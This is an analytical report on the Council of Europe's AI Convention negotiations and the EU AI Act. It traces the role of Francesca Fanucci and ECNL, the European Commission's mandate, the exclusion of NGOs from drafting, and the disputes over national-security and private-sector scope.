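# Francesca Fanucci and ECNL on the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe AI Convention

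## Francesca Fanucci, ECNL and the two European instruments on AI

Francesca Fanucci is an Italian and British lawyer who represented international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in the committee that negotiated the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence. The treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention), whose full title also refers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, five weeks after the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) came into force.

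The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act and negotiated the treaty on the EU's behalf. Fanucci's employer, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), and its allies wanted the treaty to add human-rights protection beyond what the AI Act already offered. They worried that EU positions, shaped by the AI Act, would leave the treaty weaker than it could have been.

### Fanucci, ECNL and the seat on the committee

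ECNL is an NGO based in The Hague that works on civic freedoms, such as the freedom to form associations and to protest. It began addressing technology early in that work. According to ECNL's *Civic freedom protections in standards on AI and emerging technologies*, the group contributed expertise to a UN human rights office report on new technologies and peaceful protest.

Just Security's undated author profile, *Francesca Fanucci*, describes more than 20 years of work in international and EU law. As Senior Legal Advisor at ECNL, she led its work on how civil society organisations can use EU law to defend fundamental rights and their own room to operate. EU law is her main tool, so she is probably not an opponent of EU regulation as such. The profile also mentions a Council of Europe expert committee on generative AI and freedom of expression, and a group that helped jurists of the Organisation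 of American States draft a declaration on neuroscience and human rights in 2021. ECNL's *Team* page now lists her as Head of Law and Policy.

Fanucci represented the Conference of INGOs (CINGO), the body for international NGOs at the Council of Europe, in the Committee on AI (CAI), which negotiated the treaty from 2022 to 2024. Her profile does not date this role, but the Council of Europe listed her for the Conference at the CAI's first plenary, in Rome on 4–6 April 2022, alongside Didier Schretter, who chaired an association for media education. On the opening day, ECNL announced in *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022) that it would represent the Conference there. Both names appear again in the Council of Europe's (2022) list for the second plenary that September. At the last negotiating session, on 11–14 March 2024, Fanucci was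 the only person listed for the Conference.

Fanucci knew the subject before the talks began. An earlier committee, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), had spent two years working out what a legal framework might contain, and ECNL's *Responsible AI* lists ECNL as a CAHAI member on behalf of the Conference. Fanucci's name appears in the Council of Europe's *Liste des décisions et rapport abrégé* (2021), the record of the first meeting of CAHAI's legal group that February. Delegates there were already arguing over "red lines", uses of AI that a treaty should forbid outright. They also agreed to draft provisions that could go into a binding instrument, but left the choice of instrument to governments.

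Fanucci remained involved after the negotiations, though with a gap. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2025) for the CAI's November 2025 plenary has Simon Mathijssen in the Conference's seat. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2026) includes Fanucci again, for the first plenary of CDNET, a new committee on digital technologies, in April 2026. According to the Council of Europe, CDNET is now custodian of the AI Convention.

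Hoxtell (2025) explains in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that only the Council of Europe's member states could vote in the CAI; other governments, international organisations, companies and NGOs took part without a vote. The Commission had one official on the Rome list, seven people on the September 2022 list and nine or ten on the final one (one entry looks like a misspelt duplicate), while the Conference never had more than two on any of the three.

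A seat at the negotiations did not give NGOs access to the meetings where governments drafted the text. In July 2023 a group of NGOs complained that the negotiating states had shut civil society out of the drafting group. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) reproduces the complaint. States discussed drafts among themselves first, then published them and took them to the plenary. According to *Regulating AI from Europe* (Presno Linera and Meuwese, 2025), the Council of Europe defended this as its normal practice. This matters a good deal when using NGO statements as evidence of which delegation asked for what, because the NGOs had to rely on published drafts, plenary debate and whatever delegates chose to tell them.

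### The Council of Europe is not the EU

The Council of Europe is easily confused with the EU because of its name, and the two organisations share a flag. The Council of Europe has 46 member states, including all 27 EU members. It was founded in 1949, and its mandate is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the court in Strasbourg applies. It cannot pass laws for its members. It drafts treaties, and each government decides whether to sign and ratify them.

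Much of the EU's power to pass laws rests on its internal market, the area in which goods and services move freely between member states. The AI Act is based on that power. A manufacturer that meets the Act's requirements should be able to sell an AI system in Lisbon and in Warsaw under one set of rules.

Council of Europe treaties can also reach further than EU law, because states outside Europe may join them. Hoxtell cites the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and the data protection treaty Convention 108+ as examples that gained support abroad. Eleven non-member states therefore took part in the AI talks, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. According to an official speech at the Council of Europe's *AI Policy Summit 2024* (2024), the EU negotiated for its 27 member states. The Commission thus represented more than half of the Council of Europe's 46 member governments,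 so NGOs with complaints about the text had reason to direct them at Brussels as well as Washington.

### The two instruments side by side

Presno Linera and Meuwese describe the AI Act as a law meant to improve the internal market through harmonised rules, and the AI Convention as a fundamental rights treaty on a single theme. Most of the other differences between the two follow from this one.

| | AI Act | AI Convention |
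|---|---|---|
| Legal form | EU regulation, directly applicable in all 27 member states | Treaty, binding on a state or the EU only once it has ratified |
| Purpose | One set of market rules for trustworthy, "human-centric" AI | AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Whom it binds | Mainly the companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems | The parties, which must give effect to it through their own laws and other measures |
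| Enforcement | National authorities and the Commission, with power to impose fines | National remedies and oversight bodies, plus reports to a conference of the parties; no fines and no court of its own |
| Who may join | No one joins as such; it applies in EU states and reaches foreign firms that sell there | Council of Europe members, the EU, the non-member states that negotiated it, and others by invitation |

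The widest gap in the table is in enforcement. Authorities can punish a company that breaks the AI Act, whereas a government that neglects the AI Convention faces questions from other governments and, if its own law provides for it, claims in its own courts. In the Council of Europe's member states, a person may also be able to take a case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, but under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

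Both instruments can apply to the same AI system. For example, a city welfare office might use one to help decide who receives benefits. The AI Act treats such a system as high-risk, so Article 14 requires its maker to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The maker must also meet other requirements before selling it, and the office has its own duties as the user. All of these apply to the system and to those who supply or operate it.

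The treaty affects the same office indirectly, by placing obligations on the state. A party must apply principles including transparency and oversight (Article 8), accountability (Article 9) and equality and non-discrimination (Article 10) throughout the life of an AI system. It must also ensure that people whose rights have been violated have a remedy. Suppose the software meets every technical requirement, but the office relies on its scores so heavily that applicants have no real way to contest a refusal. There may be little wrong with the software under product rules, but under a rights treaty the refusal and the state's response to it still matter. Conversely, a badly documented system can breach the AI Act before it has harmed anyone.

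The division between the two instruments is less clear than this example suggests. The AI Act also names the protection of fundamental rights among its aims. Presno Linera and Meuwese, who ask whether the instruments will compete or strengthen each other, find that both draw on a comparable list of principles and are presented as "risk-based". In *The CoE Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act*, Parona offers "a complementary view", in the words of the subtitle, but warns that shared values conceal a more complicated relationship.

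For ECNL, complementarity means that each instrument should protect what the other, given its purpose and reach, does not. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, described the treaty differently on the day it opened for signature, writing on social media that "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global" (Eunews, 2024). One social media remark is weak evidence of a negotiating policy, but in it she described the treaty as an extension of the AI Act abroad, and a treaty of that kind has less reason to go beyond the Act within the EU.

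### From the first meeting to the signing

The two texts advanced almost in step, and their final versions arrived in the same week.

- 4–6 April 2022: The CAI meets for the first time, in Rome, and drafts an outline of a binding instrument, according to Global Partners Digital, an NGO that took part.
- November 2022: EU governments give the Commission its negotiating mandate. Hoxtell reports that Commission officials had slowed the talks until they had it.
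- 11–13 January 2023: The CAI holds its third plenary, the date of which comes from the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023). Negotiations start in earnest that spring.
- December 2023: The EU's institutions settle their main differences over the AI Act.
- 11–14 March 2024: The CAI completes the treaty text. On 13 March, in the middle of its meeting, the European Parliament votes for the AI Act.
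- 17 May 2024: The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, adopts the AI Convention, as EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024) records.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
- 5 September 2024: The AI Convention opens for signature in Vilnius. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU sign.

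The EU had signed the treaty but still had to conclude it before the treaty could be binding. The European Commission proposed this in June 2025, in a package that includes its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

### What the record of Fanucci's views consists of

Very little of this is in Fanucci's own name. Reuters quoted her on the finished treaty in September 2024, around the time of the signing. A web search found no interviews with her or articles by her on the Commission's part in the negotiations. The search may have missed some, but the present evidence doesn't support crediting her with a detailed public critique of the Commission.

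ECNL's publications are the next best source. The most direct is *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024), a critical assessment from June of that year. It is unsigned and written on behalf of ECNL "as representative of the Conference of INGOs". Fanucci held the Conference's seat at the time, so she very probably shared its judgement and may have written it. Because this is an inference, it is safer to attribute the assessment to ECNL.

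Coalition statements are even further removed. NGOs that had followed CAHAI issued one when its work ended. ECNL's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021), in which it was published, found that the recommendations fell far short of what human rights required. Another accompanied the CAI's first meeting in April 2022. The July 2023 letter about the drafting group came from NGOs taking part in the CAI and distinguishes signatories from endorsers. ECNL is an endorser, along with a Nigerian NGO network, an emeritus professor of law and several doctoral students in machine learning. A text with such varied supporters will state what they agree on, and it may leave out what any one of them felt most strongly about.

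According to the Council of Europe's *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* page, the Conference of INGOs also had its own committee on human rights and AI, led by Gilbert Flam of the International League against Racism and Antisemitism. The Conference's positions on AI could therefore come from people other than its representative on the CAI.

The two fullest of these texts are of limited help on the Commission. In its June 2024 verdict, ECNL never mentions the Commission or the EU. The July 2023 protest, as ECNL published it, blames "the negotiating States" for closing the drafting group and singles out no delegation. Linking the treaty's weaknesses to the Commission requires other evidence, from the negotiating mandate, the successive drafts and people who attended the negotiations.

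## The Commission as negotiator and the dispute over alignment

The CAI first had a draft treaty to discuss when it met in Strasbourg on 21–23 September 2022. Its chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, had circulated this "zero draft" over the summer. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), the EU delegation strongly supported a binding treaty but explained that neither the Commission nor any of the 27 member states could take an official position on the text until the EU had decided on a negotiating mandate. Until then, they could only ask questions.

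Global Partners Digital wrote in *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022) that the Commission had unexpectedly asked for more time to align the draft with the AI Act, and blamed the request for the postponement of the next plenary. The CAI had planned to meet on 23–25 November but met seven weeks later, in January.

Accounts differ on how long the Commission meant to wait. Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes claimed in *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that it had told its delegates to slow the work until the AI Act was complete. The interviews behind Hoxtell's account suggest that it meant to wait only until it had the mandate, and later events support this. The mandate arrived on 21 November, two days before the original meeting date, and the talks resumed eleven months before the EU institutions settled their main differences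 over the Act.

### Why the Commission spoke for everyone

The Commission based its claim to negotiate on the EU's exclusive competence. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that may affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), which governments received that August, argued that the zero draft overlapped very significantly with the AI Act. The Act was still a proposal, but the Commission cited rulings of the EU's Court of Justice under which foreseeable future law also counts. It also listed laws already in force, including those on product safety, data protection and discrimination.

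The rule reflects a worry that a government could end up with two incompatible obligations. The zero draft defined some practices that states might prohibit, including certain kinds of emotion recognition. The Commission's proposed AI Act generally allowed emotion recognition if the people exposed to it knew about it. If the CAI had turned its definition into a firm ban, a member state that ratified the treaty might have had to forbid a product that EU law entitled the maker to sell.

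EU governments, acting through the Council of the EU, adopted the mandate in *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), which authorised the Commission to negotiate on matters within the EU's exclusive competence. The Commission had no vote in the CAI, so the arrangement depended on the loyalty of the member states, which did. The decision therefore invoked the duty of sincere cooperation, under which the EU and its members must assist each other, and called on member states at the talks to support the EU's negotiator.

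The EU's common position came out of regular talks in Brussels, where the Commission had to consult and report to a working party of national telecommunications and information society officials. Draft instructions in the Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) provided for a meeting before each negotiating session and a written report afterwards. A government that disliked the common position was supposed to oppose it in the working party, then support the result in Strasbourg. The governments therefore share responsibility for that position with the Commission.

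The governments did not give the Commission everything it wanted either. They confined the mandate to exclusive competence, which the Commission called "legally incorrect" in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). The Commission added that the whole treaty might fall within that competence, which would have left national delegates little to negotiate separately. Governments also inserted a reference to Article 114, the internal-market provision on which the AI Act is based, although the Commission objected to naming any substantive legal basis at that stage. They also recorded that national security remained their own responsibility, which later affected the treaty's scope.

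The disagreement over competence outlasted the negotiations. MLex's *EU's signature of world's first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock* describes a clash between the Commission and EU countries over who could sign. By then the Commission was arguing, in its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024), that the treaty had the same scope as the AI Act and that the EU alone should therefore become a party. This reasoning gave the Commission a legal interest in alignment, because the more closely the treaty matched the Act, the stronger the EU's claim to join alone. That interest may not have influenced its negotiators, and the proposal gives their aims as consistency with the Act and "added value" in the treaty itself.

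### The NGOs' case for a separate treaty

Eight organisations answered the EU in autumn 2022 in a joint text, which appears in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*. The Conference of INGOs endorsed the text, as did groups including Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association. The listed endorsers do not include Fanucci or ECNL.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, introduced the text on its website by writing that the two frameworks "should complement rather than copy-paste each other". The text that the eight endorsed does not contain the word "complement", although their argument leads to the same conclusion.

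They accepted that the EU needed to coordinate its position but saw no need to suspend the CAI's work while it did so. They also opposed an EU suggestion to start with less consequential parts of the treaty, such as the preamble. They pointed out that CAHAI had already considered many of the hard questions, with the support of EU member states.

Their argument begins with the different mandates of the EU, which regulates a market, and the Council of Europe, which protects rights. The difference is real, but it doesn't defeat the EU's claim to negotiate, because exclusive competence depends on whether a treaty overlaps with EU rules, whatever the treaty's purpose. The NGOs conceded that the two texts overlapped. The EU rules at stake also included data protection and anti-discrimination law, which protect rights too.

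The NGOs also claimed that market ministries handled the AI Act while ministries responsible for fundamental rights handled the treaty. The attendance list in the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) is much more mixed. Denmark, Germany and Portugal sent officials from their justice ministries, but Ireland sent four people from its department of enterprise, Austria two from its ministry for digital and economic affairs, and Bulgaria two from its ministry of innovation and growth. France sent officials from both kinds of ministry.

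By January 2023, Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes were themselves complaining that many delegates held the economic portfolio. They blamed the EU's involvement in the talks, but the September list predates the mandate, so the Commission's formal role as negotiator cannot fully explain the choice of delegates. The claim about ministries was wrong about the meeting, but it was more reasonable as a worry about whose expertise would shape the EU's position, since governments had given the file to their telecommunications working party.

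The NGOs' argument about countries outside the EU is stronger. Nineteen of the Council of Europe's 46 members are not in the EU (the NGOs wrote "almost half"), and the AI Act would apply to them only where an AI system had some connection to the EU market. The NGOs considered it illegitimate for the EU to hold up these countries' work. Sincere cooperation does not answer this objection, because it binds only the EU and its members. The EU could reply that a treaty its 27 members could not ratify would be worth little to the other 19.

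The wait was much shorter than the NGOs had feared. They had warned of a "massive" delay if the Commission could not negotiate until the end of the trilogue, the closing talks between the EU institutions on the AI Act. They also noted that the OECD and UNESCO had produced AI frameworks in about two years. But those were voluntary principles and recommendations, which governments can agree to without settling who has the power to take on binding obligations.

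The NGOs thought it "institutionally impossible" to align a risk-based market law with a rights treaty without diminishing the Council of Europe's role. They added that a weakened treaty would be a global setback, because countries outside Europe might one day join it.

Whether they were right depends on what alignment required. If the treaty only had to avoid contradicting the AI Act, it could still add duties where the Act had none. The European Commission's proposed negotiating instructions, set out in its *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022), left room for this. The Commission proposed that the treaty be fully compatible with the Act but also allow parties to grant wider protection than the treaty required. It also proposed a disconnection clause, which would let EU members apply EU law among themselves in matters the treaty covered. Such a clause could have removed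 much of the potential conflict while the treaty imposed greater duties on other parties, though people in the EU would have gained less from the treaty.

The NGOs' fear would be justified under a stricter kind of alignment that gave the treaty the same scope as the Act, since any gap in the Act would then reappear in the treaty. EU governments considered this in October 2022, when the Czech government, then chairing the Council, offered them two versions of the mandate. Only one required consistency with the Act "including as regards the scope".

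Some of the best support for complementarity came from inside the EU. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the independent authority that advises EU institutions on privacy, assessed the proposed mandate on 13 October 2022 in *Opinion 20/2022 on the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022). It endorsed the negotiations and the aim of consistency with the AI Act. But it called the Commission's approach "market-centric" because the objectives began with single-market law, and noted that the Council of Europe's remit was much broader. It advised that the treaty was an important opportunity to complement the Act by strengthening the rights of people affected by AI.

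The Supervisor and the EU's data protection board had already criticised the proposed AI Act for a "blind spot" because it did not mention the people affected by AI systems. The zero draft called these people "AI subjects" and gave them procedural rights. They could be workers directed by management software, loan applicants or asylum seekers at a border. The Supervisor welcomed this and asked the Commission to seek minimum procedural safeguards, a method for assessing effects on human rights and a ban on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks.

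Such a treaty would have been consistent with the AI Act and more protective, at least where the Act allowed stronger protections. The EU had good legal reasons to negotiate as a bloc and to avoid conflicting obligations, but neither reason obliged it to settle for a treaty that required no more than the Act.

### Drafting without the NGOs

At its September 2022 plenary, the CAI also set up a group to draft the treaty and limited it to potential parties, meaning states and the EU, a decision the NGOs would come to resent. At the same meeting it granted observer status to Fair Trials and the 5Rights Foundation, which let them attend the plenary but not the drafting group. The consequences became public in January 2023, just before the group was due to start work.

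It is not certain who asked for this. The official minutes mention only "some Delegations" that wanted a smaller format. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had proposed the exclusion. Euractiv's anonymous sources suggested that the Council of Europe's secretariat was under American pressure because it wanted the United States to sign. Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes likewise blamed "non-Member States". Hoxtell, however, writes that the United States "agreed" to limit the role of outsiders, which suggests that others wanted it too. Officials told Hoxtell that a states-only group would work faster and that leaks had been complicating the talks. It seems most likely that the United States proposed the exclusion with fairly broad consent.

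The Commission had started from a different position, at least on paper. Its proposed instructions of August 2022 opened by calling for an "open, inclusive and transparent" process and meaningful participation by civil society, and the October draft kept both points. Yet the NGOs' joint reply also objected to an EU suggestion, in the September statement, that the CAI should substantially revise how it communicated and consulted. The CAI then created the drafting group two months before the Commission had a mandate to negotiate. Hoxtell concludes that the Commission "compromised on inclusivity" by limiting the participation of non-state actors. The Commission did accept the closed group, but there is little reason to think that the idea was its own.

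In late January, AlgorithmWatch and six partner organisations protested against the exclusion in a statement, which AlgorithmWatch introduced in *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*. NGOs had also petitioned against the exclusion, saying it breached the Council of Europe's own standards on civil participation. Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes noted that civil society had taken part when the Council of Europe earlier modernised its data protection treaty.

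Because the closed group's documents were confidential, NGOs could not easily ask their members for advice. They received drafts for comment but had little time to respond, and they often repeated their points in the plenary to make sure governments had noted them. Officials told Hoxtell that the NGOs' arguments still affected the treaty's wording and especially its explanatory report.

ECNL published its objection on 4 July 2023, in the joint letter to the CAI's chair and secretariat. The signatories "deeply regret" the exclusion, which they said applied to the Council of Europe's own participants as well as to civil society observers. Fanucci is not among the individuals who endorsed the letter alongside ECNL. *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI, Rule of Law* (2023) reaffirms support for a treaty and urges governments to move quickly, citing "dramatic changes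 in country positions" in recent months. The NGOs therefore shared the governments' wish for speed but opposed the closed negotiations that were meant to achieve it.

By this time they were also worried about what the group was writing. The letter asked first for a binding treaty with a broad definition of AI and no blanket exemptions for national defence or national security. It also asked for mandatory, public impact assessments for AI systems used by public bodies or otherwise posing a high risk, criteria for banning unacceptable systems, and independent oversight with effective redress.

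## Whether EU positions lowered the treaty's ambition

Fanucci criticised the finished treaty in the press on 5 September 2024, the day of the signing. DW's *US, UK, EU sign international AI treaty* (2024) quoted her telling Reuters that the agreement had been "watered down" into a broad set of principles. She found its principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she questioned their legal certainty and enforceability. She also criticised the exemption for national security and the lighter scrutiny of private companies than of public bodies. Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence* also quotes her calling this "double standard" "disappointing".

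ECNL had made similar criticisms on 6 June, in its assessment for the Conference of INGOs. It began by mocking the phrase "seek to ensure", which the treaty uses in places where "ensure" would be firmer. It regretted that the general principles left out the preservation of health and the environment, and complained that calls to avoid blanket exemptions and double standards had been "blatantly ignored". ECNL repeated the main points a month later in *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), a guest article for EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

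Fanucci does not blame the EU for lowering the treaty's ambition in her quoted remarks, and neither does ECNL in its two texts. ECNL and the Conference also signed AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), published on 5 March, shortly before the last negotiating session. Its signatories asked for equal coverage of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemptions for national security and defence. They blamed "some negotiating states" for weakening the draft and appealed to the EU and the other negotiators to resist. Fanucci is not among the individual signatories.

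Testing the charge against the EU requires knowing what each delegation asked for, which the CAI kept confidential, as its secretariat confirmed to a legal scholar at Lund University in April 2025. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, therefore works from the CAI's published drafts. Hoxtell relies heavily on seven anonymous interviews from July and August 2025, with a Commission representative, a government participant, two members of the CAI's bureau, an AI expert and one person each from civil society and the private sector. They were recalling events more than a year old, and some had an interest in defending their own role in the talks. Press leaks provide some of the missing information.

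### National security

The claim that EU positions lowered the treaty's ambition is strongest on national security. The AI Act, as the Commission proposed it in 2021, excluded military uses but did not mention national security. Member states insisted on excluding that too, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each state. According to Hoxtell, once they had won this argument, the Commission maintained that the treaty must follow the same approach. Its representative told Hoxtell that governments had given the Commission no mandate to include national security. This account suits the Commission, but it fits what governments put on record when they adopted the mandate.

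American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, according to two of Hoxtell's interviewees, the government participant and the civil-society representative. Any government could apply to join, and the Americans did not want a country such as China to join without accepting limits on its security uses of AI. They also thought that democracies should not make exceptions for themselves in a treaty that might become a global standard. They gave way when the EU and other states would not agree.

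*Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, an April 2024 analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in the National Law Review, also counts the exclusion as an EU success. It reports that the Commission had asked to exempt national security, defence, law enforcement, and research and development. The Commission got every exemption except the one for law enforcement, although the treaty still covers research where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

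Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". SecurityWeek used this clause to illustrate Fanucci's concerns and pointed out that in tense times a government can call almost anything national security. The rest of the clause adds an "understanding" that such activities comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect the party's democratic institutions and processes. Hoxtell considers this addition a victory for civil society.

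Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, objected that pointing to obligations outside the treaty does not change the nature of its national security exemption. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian, had attended the plenaries of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which gives an opinion on each draft treaty. She also noted that governments must report on how they deal with private companies but not on their security uses of AI.

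The Conference of INGOs proposed to PACE that states should instead be able to restrict the treaty's application on security grounds only where the restriction was lawful, necessary and proportionate. The European Convention on Human Rights already works this way, and Convention 108+ also covers data processing for national security, with exceptions. The Conference added that the AI treaty only adapted existing rights to AI, and that states therefore had no good reason to exempt security from this treaty alone. PACE recommended a similar amendment in April 2024, but the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty without it.

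Article 4(2) leaves national security to the member states rather than the EU's institutions, but it does not prevent the 27 governments from accepting duties under a Council of Europe treaty, as they have done before. This weakens the EU's legal defence. The exclusion seems to have been the governments' political choice, which the Commission then brought to the talks.

Alignment with the AI Act does not fully explain the treaty's national security exemption. The Act excludes AI systems that are "exclusively" for national security purposes, according to the Commission's 2025 ratification proposal, published by EU Monitor, while the treaty excludes any activity "related to" national security interests. A system with mixed purposes therefore looks easier to exempt under the treaty than under the Act, though the treaty still covers police who use the same software against ordinary crime. Opinio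 Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) adds that the exemption applies regardless of the type of entity, so a private contractor could benefit from it too.

### Private companies

The EU and the United States reversed roles on private companies, with the United States seeking narrower coverage. The Zero Draft of June 2022 covered AI activities by both public and private actors. The United States wanted binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. The Biden administration could direct federal agencies by executive order, but it had little authority to regulate companies' use of AI, and Congress was still debating what to do. Canada, Japan and the UK supported the American position.

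At a plenary around the start of June 2023, American negotiators proposed an opt-in. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) quotes the text, under which the treaty would cover AI used "by or on behalf of the Party" and would apply to other companies only to the extent a government declared. The Commission preferred an opt-out, which would cover companies unless a government exempted them.

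A government can exempt its companies under either design, but an opt-out requires it to announce that it is exempting them from a human rights treaty. Under an opt-in, it can avoid that embarrassment by doing nothing. Euractiv reported that the Council of Europe's secretariat had gone along with the American idea to attract more members. One anonymous source also suggested that the secretariat hoped for American money to promote the treaty.

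The Commission argued that excluding companies from the treaty would weaken human rights protection and conflict with international law, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*. The Commission's position also matched the AI Act, which covers both public and private bodies. Here, alignment with the Act was a reason to broaden the treaty, the opposite of what the NGOs had feared in 2022.

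By early 2024 the talks had stalled. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The Commission offered a time-limited opt-out from certain obligations, but some EU member states undermined this position. According to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty*, Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland and Hungary supported a narrower scope so that more countries would accept the treaty. The Squire Patton Boggs analysis adds Romania. The EU's duty of sincere cooperation is meant to prevent such open disagreement.

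Ævarsdóttir quotes a letter in which NGOs proposed another solution to Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State. They argued that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should take an exception to those parts rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. The final treaty permits almost no reservations, so such an exception would have needed a special clause. The Commission's opt-out would have served much the same purpose.

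Ævarsdóttir describes how the wording changed in the last months. The December 2023 draft contained three options. Option A made no exception for companies, while B and C treated them separately and required governments only to take appropriate steps or to address the risks progressively. Opt-out versions appeared just before the final session. She preferred Option A but would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions. The drafting group produced a different compromise at the very end, which the plenary had no time to discuss meaningfully. According to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe's AI treaty*, the Commission and the American delegation had settled the scope mainly between themselves.

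Part (a) of the resulting Article 3(1) requires every party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that provides a public service under contract. Part (b) requires every party to "address risks and impacts" from the AI activities of all other private actors, in keeping with the treaty's object and purpose. Each party must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time, and it must report on what it has done within two years of joining and periodically after that.

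Suppose a bank uses AI to reject loan applications. A country that has chosen the first route must apply the treaty's rules on remedies, transparency and oversight to the bank. A country that has chosen the second might rely on guidance or an industry code, because the official commentary allows voluntary measures and does not always require new legislation. But the commentary also states that addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it. Stoyanova finds the two routes hard to tell apart and argues that part (b) places a real duty on states to regulate companies. A post on Opinio Juris gives more weight to the risk that the unclear wording will make the law unpredictable in the sector that develops and deploys much of the world's AI.

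Hoxtell and Squire Patton Boggs both call the outcome a win for the American opt-in. They are right that a government can keep its companies outside the treaty's detailed obligations. But the final clause is stronger than the June 2023 proposal, under which a government that made no declaration would have had no obligations regarding private companies. Hoxtell credits the Commission with the requirement to make a declaration, and the EU's resistance with the coverage of companies working for public bodies. The second claim seems too generous to the EU, since the American proposal already included those companies.

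The Commission had thus opposed the "double standard" that disappointed Fanucci, while several EU governments had been willing to accept it. PACE called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged all Council of Europe members to choose the first route when they ratify, which the Commission later proposed for the EU.

### Precise duties or more signatories

It is harder to say who was responsible for the vague wording that Fanucci and ECNL criticised. Stoyanova's comparison of the drafts shows how much the text lost.

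| Subject | Zero Draft, June 2022 | When it changed | Adopted treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected by AI | Rights to see relevant records, to human review and to know that they are dealing with AI | Mostly July 2023 | General duties on governments to provide remedies, safeguards and, "as appropriate for the context", notice |
| Use by public bodies | A legal basis, and a check beforehand that the use is necessary and proportionate | Narrower in January 2023, gone by July 2023 | A general duty to keep AI activities consistent with human rights obligations |
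| Unacceptable risks | Separate levels of risk, with full or partial bans for the worst | January 2023 | A duty to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" |
| National oversight | Supervisory authorities, with a procedure that could lead to bans | In stages during 2023 | One or more independent "mechanisms" that oversee compliance |

The timing of the cuts limits how far they can be attributed to the EU. The revised draft of 6 January 2023, prepared by the CAI's chair and secretariat, no longer included the risk levels. By then the Commission had held its mandate for less than seven weeks, so EU negotiators had little time to bring about that change. Most of the other cuts appeared in July 2023, after months of closed drafting in which both the Commission and the United States took part. Euractiv reported in June 2023 that "certain governments" wanted to turn rights such as data protection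 into principles, but it did not name the governments.

The Commission supported some stronger provisions. According to the Squire Patton Boggs analysis, it wanted to ban uses such as social scoring, but also wanted exceptions to the transparency rules for preventing and prosecuting crime. Digital Watch reported that the Commission was wary of going beyond the AI Act unless this strengthened human rights, but that it favoured protecting whistleblowers. The treaty does not include the article on whistleblowers that appeared in earlier drafts. The EU also backed calls to mention environmental assessments in the explanatory report, while the Conference of INGOs wanted the environment included in the treaty itself, where it would be binding.

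Hoxtell's findings about the EU's general approach are more damaging. The Commission representative said the EU's main aim was to make the treaty internationally relevant, even if this meant less strict terms. That statement deserves some weight because it does not flatter the Commission. The government participant and both members of the CAI's bureau said EU officials knew that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty, and that this guided their whole approach to the talks. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) likewise lists the treaty's international reach among the EU's objectives.

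A loosely worded transparency duty would change little in France, where the AI Act already sets detailed requirements. It might matter more in a country with no AI law, provided that country joined the treaty. If weaker wording persuaded another country to sign, EU negotiators could believe they had gained something without taking anything away from people in the EU.

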